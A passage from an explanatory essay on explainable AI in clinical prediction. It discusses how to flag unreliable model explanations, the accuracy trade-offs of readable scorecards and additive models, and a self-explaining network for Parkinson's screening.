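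For the man with the gut bleed, the screen might then read: "Estimated risk 45%. Retrained versions of the model gave between 15% and 45%. No similar patients in the training data: urea is high but creatinine is normal." This would probably help his doctor more than a list of attributions, because she would learn that the estimate is unreliable and which two results to look at.

The experiments on withholding don't show whether it would improve her decisions. Stradiotti and colleagues asked participants to rate explanations, but not to make decisions with some of them missing, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the attributions. A trial could randomly assign doctors to see a poor explanation, an empty space, a stated reason or similar patients. It would need to include both right and wrong predictions, because a message that makes doctors more cautious will help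 when the model is wrong and may hurt when it is right.

### Using a model that people can read

A hospital could avoid most of these problems by using a scoring system or an additive model. In the invented hospital, all 100 atypical patients would have a faithful explanation if the model is short enough to read.

A readable model may be less accurate. In *Trade-offs in the design of explainable prediction models for health care*, Markus, Kors and colleagues summarise their studies on real health records, in which they could build models with few inputs that performed well on various tasks. These models performed somewhat worse than more complex ones, by an amount that depended on the task. The researchers conclude that readable models may be preferable to separate explanations.

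Some designs are meant to keep the accuracy of a neural network. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Transparent Parkinson's Disease Screening* (Farfoura, Alkhatib and Connie, 2026) describes a network that detects Parkinson's disease from pressure sensors under people's feet. The network turns each recording into 16 "concepts", gives each concept a weight for that recording and bases its prediction on the weighted sum. Its AUROC was 0.916 (95% confidence interval 0.867 to 0.964), and it was not significantly worse than any of four black-box networks.

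That is weak evidence that readability doesn't reduce performance. The data came from only 306 people, and the intervals are wide enough to include a loss of several points. The paper also gives the size of the test set as 92 people in one place and as 15% of the 306, or about 46, in another.

The explanation is also less complete than a scorecard's. A doctor can check how the concepts add up, but a black-box network still computes both the concepts and their weights. Farfoura and colleagues interpreted the concepts afterwards by comparing them with the sensor readings. If a concept labelled "uneven steps" also responds to an old knee injury, its label will be misleading even though the sum is correct.

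For an unusual patient, switching to a readable model can make the explanation accurate but the prediction wrong. An additive model can't add extra risk for having a high fever and a slow pulse together. If that combination raises the risk to 40%, the model will probably underestimate it, and its explanation will accurately show how it reached the wrong number. A scorecard may have no entry for a patient's rare disease, though the doctor can see that the disease is missing.

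Adding an entry for the disease doesn't solve the problem when the data are sparse. Markus and colleagues found that both the choice of inputs and the signs of their coefficients were unstable in the models they studied. In Luo's asthma data from Intermountain, 2.4% of the training records that mentioned cystic fibrosis preceded a hospital visit (95% confidence interval 1.3% to 4.2%). The interval includes the 3.6% average for all records, so we can't tell from these data whether cystic fibrosis raises or lowers the chance of a visit. One version of a scorecard might add points for it and the next might subtract them.
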